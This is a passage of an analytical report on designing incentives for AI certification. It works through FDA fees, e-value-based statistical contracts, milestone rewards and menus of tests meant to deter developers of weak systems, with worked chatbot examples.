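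The fee does little to deter makers of ineffective drugs. Adding it to the cost of Bates and colleagues' $50 million trial raises the break-even value of approval under their loosest rule from about $1 billion to $1.1 billion. The fee is meant to pay for reviews. The FDA spent $1.36 billion of fee income and $399 million of taxpayer money on reviewing drugs in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

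Application fees supply only a fifth of the planned income, and annual fees on approved products supply the rest. The agency first works out a total for the year under a formula set by Congress, then sets the fees to raise it. An extra approval therefore mainly spreads that total over more products instead of increasing the agency's income. An AI certifier could use the same method to weaken the link between its income and its decisions.

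The FDA still needs the industry's cooperation, because it negotiates its fee programme with drug companies and Congress has to renew the programme every five years. The agency's current authority to charge fees expires in September 2027 (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026).

Small companies can avoid the fee on their first application. The FDA defines them as businesses with fewer than 500 employees, including those of affiliated companies, so a large company can't qualify by applying through a small subsidiary. The company also can't have an approved drug on the market, according to AGG (2018), a law firm. In the programme's early days, small companies paid half of the $100,000 fee, and the trade publication Pink Sheet reported that they paid it a year after applying, which helped those short of cash.

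Proposals from August 2026, which need legislation, would limit the waiver to companies based in the US and halve the fee for applicants with data from an early-stage US trial. These rules would favour applicants by location rather than by the quality of their drugs. At a meeting on the proposals, the FDA heard questions about whether the discount would bring in more applications. Any increase would probably be small, because the discount would save about $2.3 million, less than 5% of the cost of Bates and colleagues' trial.

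Waiving the FDA's fee is fairly safe because a small company still has to pay for its trials, which are the real deterrent. An AI certifier that relied on fees or deposits to deter weak developers would lose more by waiving them. It could still exempt developers that had little to gain from a certificate, but headcount would be a poor way to identify them. An AI company with 50 staff may be bidding for a $5 million contract, and if its system is weak, the deposit should deter it. The certifier would do better to base the exemption on the developer's sales and the contracts it hopes to win.

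## Rewards that grow with the strength of the evidence

Fees and deposits change what a developer loses by applying. A certifier could instead limit what the developer gains, allowing a small benefit for moderate evidence and a large one for strong evidence. Bates and colleagues call this arrangement a statistical contract. The developer pays C, the certifier tests the developer's system, and the results set a cap on what the developer may earn from the certificate.

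The limit matters when a certificate is worth more than the certifier expected. Suppose applying costs $1 million, the certificate is worth $20 million and a weak developer has a 5% chance of passing, so it breaks even on average. If large customers then begin to require the certificate and its value rises to $200 million, the same developer gains $9 million on average. Under a statistical contract, the same evidence would still entitle it to only $20 million.

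### Measuring evidence with e-values

Bates and colleagues measure evidence with an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis, that the product falls short of the requirement, is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, compares it to the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if that hypothesis is true. Turning $1 into $100 in a fair game takes a lot of luck, so an e-value of 100 is good evidence that the null hypothesis is false. The name is only a few years old, but Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, trace the idea back most of a century.

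For the chatbot, the null hypothesis is a failure rate of at least 1%, and the developer bets that the true rate is 0.1%. The e-value starts at 1. After each test, the certifier multiplies the e-value by the probability of the result at a 0.1% failure rate, divided by the probability of the same result at a 1% rate. A pass multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

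For a borderline weak system, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the e-value doesn't grow on average. For a worse system, the average multiplier is below 1. For the strong system, it is about 1.008, so the e-value averages 11.5 after 300 tests. With no failures, the e-value reaches 10 after 255 tests and 100 after 509. Each failure cancels the gain from about 254 passed tests.

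The table shows what happens after 300 tests if applying costs $1 million and the developer may earn up to $1 million times the e-value.

| Failures in 300 tests | E-value | Most the developer may earn | Chance for a borderline weak system | Chance for the strong system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.1 | $15.1 million | 4.9% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 1.5 | $1.5 million | 14.9% | 22.2% |
| 2 | 0.15 | $150,000 | 22.4% | 3.3% |
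| 3 or more | Under 0.02 | Under $20,000 | 57.8% | 0.4% |

On average, the borderline weak developer may earn $1 million, which only covers its costs. The strong developer may earn $11.5 million, and a weak developer whose system fails 3% of the time may earn about $4,000.

### Why weak developers can't profit

The proof takes two lines, where E is the e-value.

- A developer that may earn C × E makes a profit of at most CE − C, or C(E − 1).
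- For a weak developer, E averages at most 1, so its profit averages at most zero.

The argument also works in reverse. If a reward never lets weak developers profit on average, dividing it by C gives a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 for them, which is an e-value. Every rule that deters weak developers, including an ordinary pass/fail test, is therefore C times an e-value. If a weak developer passes 5% of the time, a pass counts as an e-value of 20 and a failure as 0, so the certificate may be worth up to 20 times C, which is the same limit the C/R bar sets.

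Bates and colleagues prove that only contracts like these give the best worst-case outcome. If every developer is weak, the certifier can do no better than to certify nobody, so no contract can have a worst case above zero. The certifier's outcome never falls below zero under a contract that deters weak developers, but it does under any other contract once there are enough weak developers.

The theorem alone is little help in choosing a contract, because refusing every developer would also satisfy it. Bates and colleagues therefore show that, among the contracts that deter weak developers, the one offering a choice of every possible e-value attracts the most strong developers. It also does the most good if the benefit of a strong product rises in proportion to what its maker may earn. Under this contract, each developer proposes a formula before testing begins, and the certifier checks that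 the formula averages at most 1 for every system that falls short.

As with drug makers, developers that are unsure whether their systems are strong may still apply. For example, a developer that thinks its system has a 10% chance of being strong and a 90% chance of being borderline expects to earn about $2 million from the 300-test contract.

### What a strong developer would choose

If a developer could earn at most R from its certificate, it gains nothing from permission to earn more. It wants the best chance of earning R under a formula that gives weak developers no more than C on average. Dividing both amounts by R turns this into the standard statistical problem of finding the most powerful test with a false positive rate of at most C/R. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test is a likelihood-ratio test, which approves a system if its results are sufficiently more probable for a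 strong system than for a weak one.

A strong developer therefore chooses an all-or-nothing certificate at level C/R. Tetenov's regulator would set the same level, but would need to know R to do so. Here the developer picks the level, and asking for a larger reward commits it to a stricter test.

Bates and colleagues illustrate this with a trial whose result follows a normal distribution, with an average of 0 for an ineffective product and 1 for an effective one. Under the usual 5% bar, the effective product has a 26% chance of approval. If approval is worth five times the cost of the trial, its maker would choose a 20% bar, which raises the chance to 56%. If approval is worth 50 times the cost, the maker has to accept a 2% bar, which lowers the chance to 15%.

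For the chatbot, an all-or-nothing contract could let a developer earn about $20.4 million if all 300 tests are clean and nothing otherwise. The strong developer would earn $15.1 million on average, rather than the $11.5 million it would earn under the graded contract. It would be betting as if its system never fails, although it knows the failure rate is 0.1%. The contract keeps weak developers out, but the strong developer's choice of formula doesn't reveal how safe its system is.

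No safe contract can allow more than $20.4 million for 300 clean tests, because a borderline weak system produces that result 4.9% of the time. A strong developer with a larger market can raise this limit by passing more tests. Bates and colleagues point out that e-values typically grow exponentially with the number of tests, while the cost of testing may grow only linearly. With 600 clean tests, the limit rises to about $416 million, even if C stays at $1 million.

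### Evidence that builds up over time

Developers often want to see some results before deciding whether to continue, but an ordinary test doesn't allow this. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps collecting data and checks the p-value after every result is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

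The chatbot's running e-value remains valid however often the developer looks at it. Ville's inequality implies that a weak developer has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching an e-value of 10, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100, even if it keeps testing forever.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) uses e-values to design contracts in which the developer pays C once and stops testing whenever it likes. If the developer is rewarded only at the end, the certifier can safely allow a reward of C times the final e-value. Rewards during testing are harder to set safely, because the developer keeps them even if later tests go badly. If the certifier paid C times the highest e-value reached so far, a weak developer could profit from a lucky streak.

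Milestones solve this problem. The certifier promises to give the developer a reward r when the evidence first reaches a level e. A weak developer reaches that level with probability at most 1/e, so its expected reward from that milestone is at most r/e. The contract is safe if the sum of r/e over all milestones is at most C.

Suppose C is $1 million and the certifier promises $4 million at level 10 and a further $60 million at level 100. The first milestone uses $0.4 million of the budget and the second uses the remaining $0.6 million. With unlimited tests, the borderline weak developer's chances of reaching the two levels are only slightly below 10% and 1%, so it almost breaks even. The strong developer reaches level 10 after about 340 tests on average and level 100 after about 680, and eventually earns the full $64 million. A single unlucky failure delays it but doesn't disqualify it,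 which resolves one of the complaints about the original chatbot test.

The certifier could divide the budget differently, offering $9 million at level 10 and $10 million at level 100 to suit a start-up that needs revenue soon, or $1 million and $90 million to suit a developer with a large market. Early milestones also help developers that expect to replace their models quickly. In one of Chugg and colleagues' simulations, which put 80% of the budget on the last milestone, simple fixed bets earned at least 98% of the best possible return when rewards lost 0.5% of their value with each round of delay. When rewards lost 10% per round, one standard betting rule earned only 63%.

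How fast evidence builds up depends on the developer's bet. A system that fails once in 200 attempts meets the 1% requirement, but if its developer bets on a 0.1% failure rate, it has only about a 60% chance of ever reaching level 10. If the developer bets on 0.5% instead, a clean test multiplies the e-value by 1.005 and a failure only halves it, so the system reaches level 10 after about 1,500 tests on average. A developer that doesn't know its failure rate can adjust the bet as results come in, as long as it sets each bet before the next test.

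Chugg and colleagues' contract has a single cost at the start. Bates and colleagues also have a version for schemes that charge for each round, such as quarterly tests, as long as the certifier fixes the maximum number of rounds in advance. Suppose a developer pays $1 million for the first round and its e-value is 10, so it may earn $10 million. It takes $4 million and stakes the other $6 million on the second round, plus that round's $1 million fee. An e-value of 10 in the second round would turn the $7 million into $70 million, while an e-value of 0.1 would leave $700,000. In a simulation with up to five rounds, makers of effective products usually needed fewer than five, which saved them the cost of the rest.

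Different testers can combine their evidence by multiplying their e-values, because the product of independent e-values is also an e-value. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) notes that combining p-values typically requires special corrections.

This assumes that the system stays the same. A developer that replaces its model has to start again from an e-value of 1, and the new budget can't exceed what the new round costs. This limit also keeps developers of weak systems from profiting, on average, from cheap retests. If a retest costs $10,000 and a weak system has a 5% chance of passing, a pass can be worth at most $200,000. In the earlier example of cheap retests, a pass was worth $1 million.

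### False reports and hidden substitutions

A certifier may also have to rely on what developers report about their own systems. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, studies facts that affect the data but don't determine whether a product meets the requirement. For example, a certifier that scores each answer on a scale instead of marking it pass or fail may care only about the average score, but it also needs to know how much the scores vary, because a good average is more likely to be luck when they vary a lot.

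If the certifier relies on the developer's own report of the variation, a developer can make a weak system profitable by understating it. Suppose, in Ramdas's simplest example, that a developer with a useless product claims an improvement of one standard deviation and understates that standard deviation by a fifth. The formula then gives the developer about 1.55 times its costs on average. To prevent this, every contract the certifier offers must deter weak developers at every possible level of variation, including levels that contradict the developer's report.

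Ramdas constructs contracts whose rewards grow with the strength of the evidence and that make honest reporting the most profitable choice for strong developers. Ramdas assumes that the certifier knows C, that developers care only about average earnings, and that developers report before a test that the certifier can verify. Ramdas considers manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle". The contracts also wouldn't stop a developer from lying about who its customers are, since the certifier would use that information to choose the tests.

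A developer could also pass certification with one model and then serve customers another. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies customers who pay for an expensive model but can't see whether the provider is using a cheaper one. Paying for each success may not prevent this. In the paper's data from an AI agent leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run. If the customer leaves after the first success, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses, and reaching that success costs 2.75 times as much with Opus. A bonus for a perfect record also fails if customers leave after the first failure, because every record then ends with a failure and the provider never earns the bonus.

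Velasevic and colleagues prove that the cheapest contract that works no matter when the customer leaves is a multiple of a running likelihood-ratio test, the same kind of calculation as the chatbot's e-value. The provider in their setting can choose to serve the better model, but a weak developer doesn't have one. A certifier that wanted to keep out weak developers and also stop capable ones from serving a worse model would have to test the system before certifying it and keep testing what customers receive.

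### What an AI certifier could limit

Bates and colleagues describe the reward as a licence to earn up to a certain profit. An AI certifier would more likely control something that leads to profit, such as the number of users its certificate covers. The certifier could use the milestones above by working out what each unit of that benefit is worth to a weak developer. The second column of the table gives invented values.

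| Benefit | Value to a weak developer | Limit at level 10 ($4 million) | Added at level 100 ($60 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users covered | $10 of profit per user | 400,000 users | 6 million users |
| Government contracts | 20% profit margin | $20 million in contracts | $300 million |
| Insurance | 9 cents per dollar of cover | $44 million of cover | $667 million |
| Legal protection | 2 cents per dollar of claim | Claims up to $200 million | $3 billion |

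The insurance figure assumes that a weak developer has a 10% chance of a serious accident but pays a premium based on a strong developer's 1% chance. The legal figure comes from the earlier illustration of Connecticut's pilot, in which a weak developer has a 20% chance of facing a claim and verification lowers its chance of losing by ten percentage points. Insurance and legal protection are worth more to weak developers than to strong ones, so the certifier has to base the limits on what these benefits are worth to weak developers. A certifier that offered several of these benefits at once would have to divide the same budget among them.

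Limiting the number of users a certificate covers also limits the damage if a weak developer applies anyway. Such a developer has about a 10% chance of reaching 400,000 covered users and a 1% chance of adding 6 million more, so its certificate covers about 100,000 users on average.

### Whether a voluntary certifier could use these contracts

The evidence for these contracts consists of proofs and simulations, and the contracts require more control than most voluntary certifiers have. A certifier can't limit what a developer earns without a certificate. Even the FDA, which can keep a drug off the market, doesn't cap companies' profits. Without such a cap, everyone outside the covered group is unprotected, but the deterrent is no weaker, because it depends only on what the certificate adds to a developer's earnings.

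A more serious problem arises if the certificate brings in money that the certifier can't limit. Suppose a chatbot has 20 million users and its certificate officially covers 400,000 of them. If the developer can advertise the certificate to all 20 million and earns an extra $1 from each, it gains $20 million as soon as it reaches level 10. A borderline weak developer has about a 10% chance of reaching that level, so it now gains about $2 million on average by applying. To prevent this, the certifier could report its results only to the agency, insurer or customer that applies the limit, instead of issuing a public seal.

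The certifier may also not know C. If it assumes $1 million but a developer can reuse old work and spends only $100,000, the milestones above give a borderline weak developer an average profit of about $900,000. It is safer for the certifier to guess low. If it counts only a $100,000 fee that it collects itself, developers need an e-value ten times as high for the same reward, which takes about 255 more clean tests. Running those tests on a chatbot may be a minor expense for a strong developer. Any part of the fee that a charity or government pays doesn't count, because the developer doesn't risk losing it.

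Existing evidence undermines these contracts too, because developers can look at their results before deciding whether to apply. Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts*, show that in general a contract could then deter weak developers only if none of their possible results earned more than the cost of applying, which would make the contract useless. An ordinary e-value contract still limits the total damage, because rewards average at most C per weak developer when the average includes those that saw bad results and stayed away.

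The tests also have to be as independent as the formula assumes. In the earlier example of 30 dangerous requests, each reworded in ten ways, suppose the certifier multiplied the results as if they came from 300 separate tests. A borderline weak system's e-value would then average about 11 instead of 1, so its developer would earn about 11 times its costs on average. The certifier should count each request once. If it can't remove the error but knows the average e-value is at most, for example, 1.2, it can divide every reward by 1.2.

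Skilled testers follow up on whatever seems to work instead of choosing requests at random. Zhou and colleagues adapt e-values to this kind of testing. Their method can show that a particular tester's strategy won't find a group of requests on which the system falls short. In their experiments, it sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. But unless the tester is good enough to find any such weakness eventually, passing doesn't show that the whole system is sound. A weak developer that expects the tester to miss its system's fault therefore still has a reason to apply.

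Government purchasing probably fits these conditions best. An agency decides how large a contract to award, can order new tests at the applicant's expense, and could start with a small contract and enlarge it as the evidence grows. Other customers might still treat the contract as an endorsement, which would give the applicant some benefit that the agency couldn't limit.

App stores could also reward stronger evidence, because they control how prominently they display each product. Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas give the way an app store divides traffic among its listings as an example of a reward that could depend on evidence. Such a reward would have little effect on a developer that reaches most of its customers directly.

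AIUC-1 already has some of the parts needed for rewards that grow with the evidence. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, repeats them every three months and offers certified companies access to insurance, so an insurer could raise a policy's limit as the e-value grows. But companies also get a badge they can show to any customer. Applicants fix faults during certification, so only tests of the final version could count towards the e-value.

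Connecticut would have to change the law to tie its pilot's rewards to the strength of the evidence, because a verified developer can currently use its verification as evidence regardless of how strong its test results were. Legislators could restrict that right to claims below a certain size and raise the limit for developers with stronger evidence, but the public seal would remain a separate benefit. The tiered certificate that Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose resembles a set of milestones, except that buyers would decide what each tier is worth and developers could use existing evidence to qualify for the lowest tier. ISO/IEC 42001 is the poorest fit because a management audit doesn't produce an e-value for a system's failure rate.

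## Menus of tests that separate confident developers from doubtful ones

Many developers don't know whether their system meets the requirement, but they usually know the odds better than the certifier does. A certifier that knew these odds could give doubtful developers a stricter test. It can't just ask, because every developer would claim to be confident. Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025), in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, show that the certifier can learn these odds by letting developers choose among tests offered on different terms.

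Each item on the menu combines an evidence bar, a fee (the whole cost of applying, C) and a reward for passing. Before testing begins, the developer picks one item or chooses not to apply.

### A choice of two tests

Suppose a strong system scores three standard deviations better on a safety test, on average, than a borderline weak one. A strong developer then passes 91.2% of the time with a 5% bar and 66.4% of the time with a 0.5% bar. The certifier offers two items:

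- The lenient test has a 5% bar. It costs $5.58 million, and passing is worth $11.60 million.
- The strict test has a 0.5% bar. It costs $2.04 million, and passing is worth $7.59 million.

A developer with a 20% chance of being weak passes the lenient test about 74% of the time. It earns $8.58 million on average, or $3 million after the fee. The table compares it with two developers that are more doubtful.

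| Developer's chance of being weak | Average gain from the lenient test | Average gain from the strict test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +$3 million | +$2 million | Lenient test |
| 60% | −$1 million | $0 | Strict test |
| 90% | −$4 million | −$1.5 million | Stay out |

Developers with less than a 40% chance of being weak choose the lenient test, those between 40% and 60% choose the strict one, and the rest stay out. A developer at 60% only breaks even on the strict test, so in practice the certifier would charge slightly less for it.

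A lenient test therefore doesn't have to attract weak applicants, as long as the certifier charges a price that only confident developers will pay. If the lenient test had the same fee and reward as the strict test, every developer with less than about a 75% chance of being weak would apply.

The two tests' certificates are also about equally reliable. If developers who take the lenient test each have a 20% chance of being weak, 1.4% of its certificates go to weak developers. If the doubtful developers who take the strict test each have a 60% chance, the figure is 1.1%. If they took the lenient test instead, 7.6% of their certificates would go to weak developers.

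The menu doesn't always improve much on a single test. With 100 developers who each have a 20% chance of being weak and 100 who each have a 60% chance, the menu certifies about 100 of the 120 strong developers and an average of 1.3 of the 80 weak ones. If all of them took a single test with a bar of about 1.6%, the certifier would make as many false approvals and still certify about 97 strong developers. Shi and colleagues, however, give an example in which a single test does substantially worse than tests matched to each applicant.

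### Why the choice reveals the odds

Each test on the menu works like a bet by the developer on its own system. On average, a strong developer gains $5 million from the lenient test and a weak one loses $5 million, while with the strict test a strong developer gains $3 million and a weak one loses $2 million. Because the lenient test is the larger bet, it appeals only to developers that are fairly sure their systems are strong.

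If q is the developer's chance of being weak, its average gain from an item is

R[qa + (1 − q)b] − C.

The part in square brackets is the developer's overall chance of passing. As q rises from 0 to 1, the gain falls by R(b − a), which is the size of the bet. It is about $10 million for the lenient test and $5 million for the strict one.

On a graph of average gain against q, each item is a downward-sloping straight line. A developer picks the highest line at its own value of q. With many items, these highest points form a convex curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Shi and colleagues prove that every menu that separates developers produces such a curve. They also prove that a certifier can build a separating menu from any such curve that keeps falling and doesn't drop below zero for the most doubtful developer the certifier wants to attract.

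In symbols, let G(q) be the height of the curve and g its slope at p. The menu separates developers if, for every q other than p,

G(q) > G(p) + g(q − p).

The right-hand side is what a developer with odds q would gain from the item meant for a developer with odds p. The condition is that the developer with odds q always does better with its own item.

To design the lenient item, the certifier could choose a gain of $3 million for a developer with a 20% chance of being weak, and a slope of −$10 million at that point. The reward is then $10 million divided by b − a, or $11.60 million. The developer earns $8.58 million of this on average, so the fee has to be $5.58 million.

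A menu with more items lets the regulator infer more precisely how likely each applicant's product is to be ineffective. Shi and colleagues work out a menu for five kinds of applicant, for whom that chance ranges from 30% to 70%. The test is weaker, with an effect of one standard deviation, and the regulator accepts that a quarter of approvals will be false. An ineffective product would clear the five bars 74%, 38%, 18%, 7% and 2% of the time. The most confident applicants take the 74% option, so the regulator relies almost entirely on its price to keep doubtful applicants away.

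### The link to forecasting

Statisticians use proper scoring rules to get honest forecasts. Under such a rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the square of her error, counting rain as 1 and a dry day as 0. If she thinks the chance of rain is 20%, she expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20%, 0.20 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%.

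A developer choosing from the menu is in effect forecasting its own chance of being weak, and Shi and colleagues show that a separating menu works as a proper scoring rule. Scoring rules normally base payments on the actual outcome, but a certifier may never learn whether a system was weak. It has to base the payments on an imperfect test result, which limits the scoring rules it can create.

Developers can earn more by exaggerating even when rewards grow with the evidence. Ramdas shows that under a simple likelihood-ratio contract, a developer with a good product earns more on average by claiming a larger improvement than the true one. If the true improvement is one standard deviation, an honest claim brings in an average of about 2.7 times the developer's costs, and a claim of two standard deviations brings in 7.4 times. Ramdas designs menus that reveal how good a product is, while Shi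 and colleagues' menus reveal how likely it is to be good at all.

### What separation costs the certifier

The confident developer gains $3 million from the menu, but would gain only $2 million if the certifier offered just the strict test. If the certifier pays the rewards, separating the developers costs it that extra $1 million.

Shi and colleagues prove that the certifier can make this cost as small as it likes. For example, it could charge $2.62 million for the lenient test and offer a $6.38 million reward. The confident developer would gain $2.1 million from the lenient test and still prefer it, while the doubtful one would lose $0.1 million on it and stay with the strict test. The confident developer accepts a smaller reward because it is more likely to pass.

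Under the cheaper menu, each developer prefers its own item by a smaller margin, only $0.1 million, so a small mistake about the fee or the odds could change its choice.

The certifier also needs to know how often strong developers pass each test. Shi and colleagues calculate the effect of a wrong estimate when the menu has a fixed reward. If strong products do better on the test than the certifier assumed, the share of false approvals hardly rises above the target, but if they do worse, it can rise a lot. They recommend designing the menu for the weakest plausible effect.

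### When customers set the reward

A voluntary certifier usually can't choose R, because customers decide what a certificate is worth. Customers who understood the two-item menu would have little reason to pay more for one certificate than the other, since both are about equally reliable.

The certifier can still separate developers by changing only the fee. If either certificate is worth $10 million, a developer with a 20% chance of being weak would pay up to $2.1 million extra for the lenient test, because the developer is more likely to pass it. A developer with a 60% chance would pay only $1.3 million extra, so any surcharge between these amounts would separate the two.

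This approach fails if the bar is too loose. Raising the bar from 5% to 20% increases a strong developer's chance of passing from 91% to 98%, but a weak developer's from 5% to 20%. Doubtful developers would then pay more for the looser test than confident ones would. Shi and colleagues show that, with a fixed reward, each percentage point added to the bar must raise the strong pass rate by more than a point. In this example, that rules out any bar above about 6.7%. Varying the reward and keeping the fee fixed is even less promising. It works only if the ratio of the strong pass rate to the weak pass rate rises as the bar loosens, and in ordinary tests that ratio falls.

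The original chatbot certifier couldn't use its two tests as a menu in this way. Cutting the attempts from 300 to 100 raises the borderline weak developer's chance of passing by 32 percentage points and the strong developer's by 16. If both certificates had the same value, the weak developer would pay about twice as much as the strong one to switch to the shorter test. The menu could work only if the shorter test's certificate were worth at least 28% more than the longer test's.

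A chatbot certifier hardly needs a menu if it can run the earlier test with 2,000 attempts. Menus are more useful when evidence is expensive, such as when experts have to judge every answer. But a certifier that relies on expert judgement may not know its pass rates well enough to set the prices.

### Ordinary tiers sort developers the other way

In most tiered schemes, the higher tier requires more evidence and brings a larger reward. Suppose a certifier uses the same two tests. The top tier has a 0.5% bar, costs $1.5 million and is worth $6 million. The lower tier has a 5% bar, costs $1 million and is worth $3 million.

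| Developer's chance of being weak | Average gain from the top tier | Average gain from the lower tier | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +$1.7 million | +$1.2 million | Top tier |
| 60% | +$0.1 million | +$0.2 million | Lower tier |
| 90% | −$1.1 million | −$0.6 million | Stay out |

Confident developers again choose the item with the larger bet, but this time it comes with the strict test. About 0.2% of top-tier certificates go to weak developers, compared with 7.6% of lower-tier ones. Customers who check the tier learn something useful. But the certifier has given the easier test to the developers most likely to be weak, and customers who check only for a certificate won't notice.

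The tiers that Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose would sort developers less clearly, because they measure more than confidence in a system's safety. A system that does very well on safety and transparency but has no long-term evidence of its benefits would get an entry-level certificate. A developer in the lowest tier might therefore be doubtful or just new. Developers could also qualify for that tier with existing evidence, so applying wouldn't require betting on a future result.

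If the certifier awards whichever tier the evidence supports, every developer can aim for the top tier, so the certifier can't infer a developer's confidence from its application. To do so, the certifier would have to make developers name a tier in advance and penalize those that fell short.

### Fear of rejection

Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013), in *Fear of Rejection?*, study sellers who choose between a demanding certifier and an easier one. When sellers differ in their odds of passing and know those odds, the confident ones go to the demanding certifier, as in the ordinary tiers. Sellers it rejects can try the easier one later, and buyers usually can't tell that they were rejected first.

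The lower tier's reputation suffers when buyers can't tell whether its products were first rejected by the top tier. Suppose half of all products are worth $10 million to buyers and the rest $4 million, sellers don't know which they have, and the delay from a second application costs a tenth of the sale price. Certification is free and always accurate. If every seller went straight to the lower tier, buyers would pay $7 million for each product. But a seller who tried the top tier first would get $10 million half the time and $6.3 million, after the cost of the delay, the other half, for an average of $8.15 million.

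So every seller tries the top tier first. Buyers then realise that all lower-tier products have failed the top test and pay only $4 million for them. Sellers average $6.8 million, less than if they had all gone to the lower tier.

If the certifier had to publish rejections, a seller who tried the top tier alone would also average $6.8 million, so all sellers would choose the lower tier and get $7 million. Farhi and colleagues prove that such a rule never hurts sellers in their basic model, but it can leave buyers knowing less. In this example, buyers could no longer tell a $10 million product from a $4 million one. Publishing rejections could likewise leave the top tier of an AI certification scheme with no applicants.

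A single certifier that reported the exact grade would avoid the delay, which costs sellers $0.2 million on average. Sellers would prefer this service if it cost less than that, and buyers would learn which products were better. This supports putting all the tiers in one scheme, although only the test results would then distinguish developers, and their choices would reveal nothing.

### Developers that misjudge their odds

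A developer's choice from a menu reveals what it believes about itself, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 20% chance of being weak when the true figure is 80%. It chooses the lenient test, expecting to gain $3 million, and loses $3 million on average. If everyone who took the lenient test were equally overconfident, 18% of the certificates would go to weak developers. With the strict test, about 3% would, so overconfident developers can make a menu less safe than a single strict test.

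The certifier can look for overconfidence in its own records. If everyone who chose the lenient test really had less than a 40% chance of being weak, at least 57% of them should pass on average. The overconfident developers would pass only 22% of the time. But the certifier needs enough applicants to tell overconfidence from bad luck, and by then some weak developers will already have certificates.

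### Wealth and market size

Shi and colleagues assume that applicants care only about their average gain. But a small developer might choose the strict test even if it is confident, because it can't risk $5.58 million. Suppose a developer has $8 million and dislikes losing half its wealth as much as it likes doubling it. With a 20% chance of being weak, it would choose the strict test. Its chance of passing would fall from 74% to 53%, though the certificates would be no less reliable.

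Shi and colleagues' earlier work on cautious drug companies helps a regulator set a single test, but a certifier offering a menu of tests couldn't interpret a developer's choice without knowing both the developer's wealth and its attitude to risk.

Differences in market size are a bigger threat to this separation. If customers set the rewards and a developer has four times as many of them, passing the lenient test might be worth $46.4 million to it and passing the strict one $30.4 million. With the original fees, even a developer with a 90% chance of being weak would gain about $0.7 million from the lenient test and $0.1 million from the strict one, so it would choose the lenient test, as a confident developer would.

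The certifier could solve this by charging four times as much, which would make every gain and loss four times as large and leave the choices unchanged. But it would need a reliable estimate of what the certificate was worth to each applicant. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their model allows for only one kind of private information, but a developer may hide both its odds and its likely sales.

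### Collusion with the certifier

A certifier that keeps the fees would earn $5.58 million from each lenient test and $2.04 million from each strict one, so it would have a reason to steer doubtful developers towards the lenient test by exaggerating their chances. It could also let a favoured developer take the lenient test on the strict test's terms. A developer with a 60% chance of being weak would gain almost $1 million, which it could share with the certifier.

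Farhi and colleagues assume that certifiers keep to their announced rules, but they describe how credit-rating agencies have weakened such rules by selling advice. A client could pay an agency to explain its likely rating, then decide whether to pay for the rating. Similar advice in an AI scheme would remove the risk of paying for a test and failing it. If a developer with a 90% chance of being weak could learn its result before paying for the lenient test, it would pay only in the 14% of cases where it was going to pass. It would gain about $0.8 million on average, minus the cost of the advice.

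To prevent this, an independent body could collect the fees, record each developer's choice before testing, and forbid certifiers from selling advice to applicants. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also call for regular reviews of whether different certifiers reach consistent results. Those reviews could compare pass rates on the lenient test, since a certifier that let doubtful developers take it would probably have a lower pass rate.
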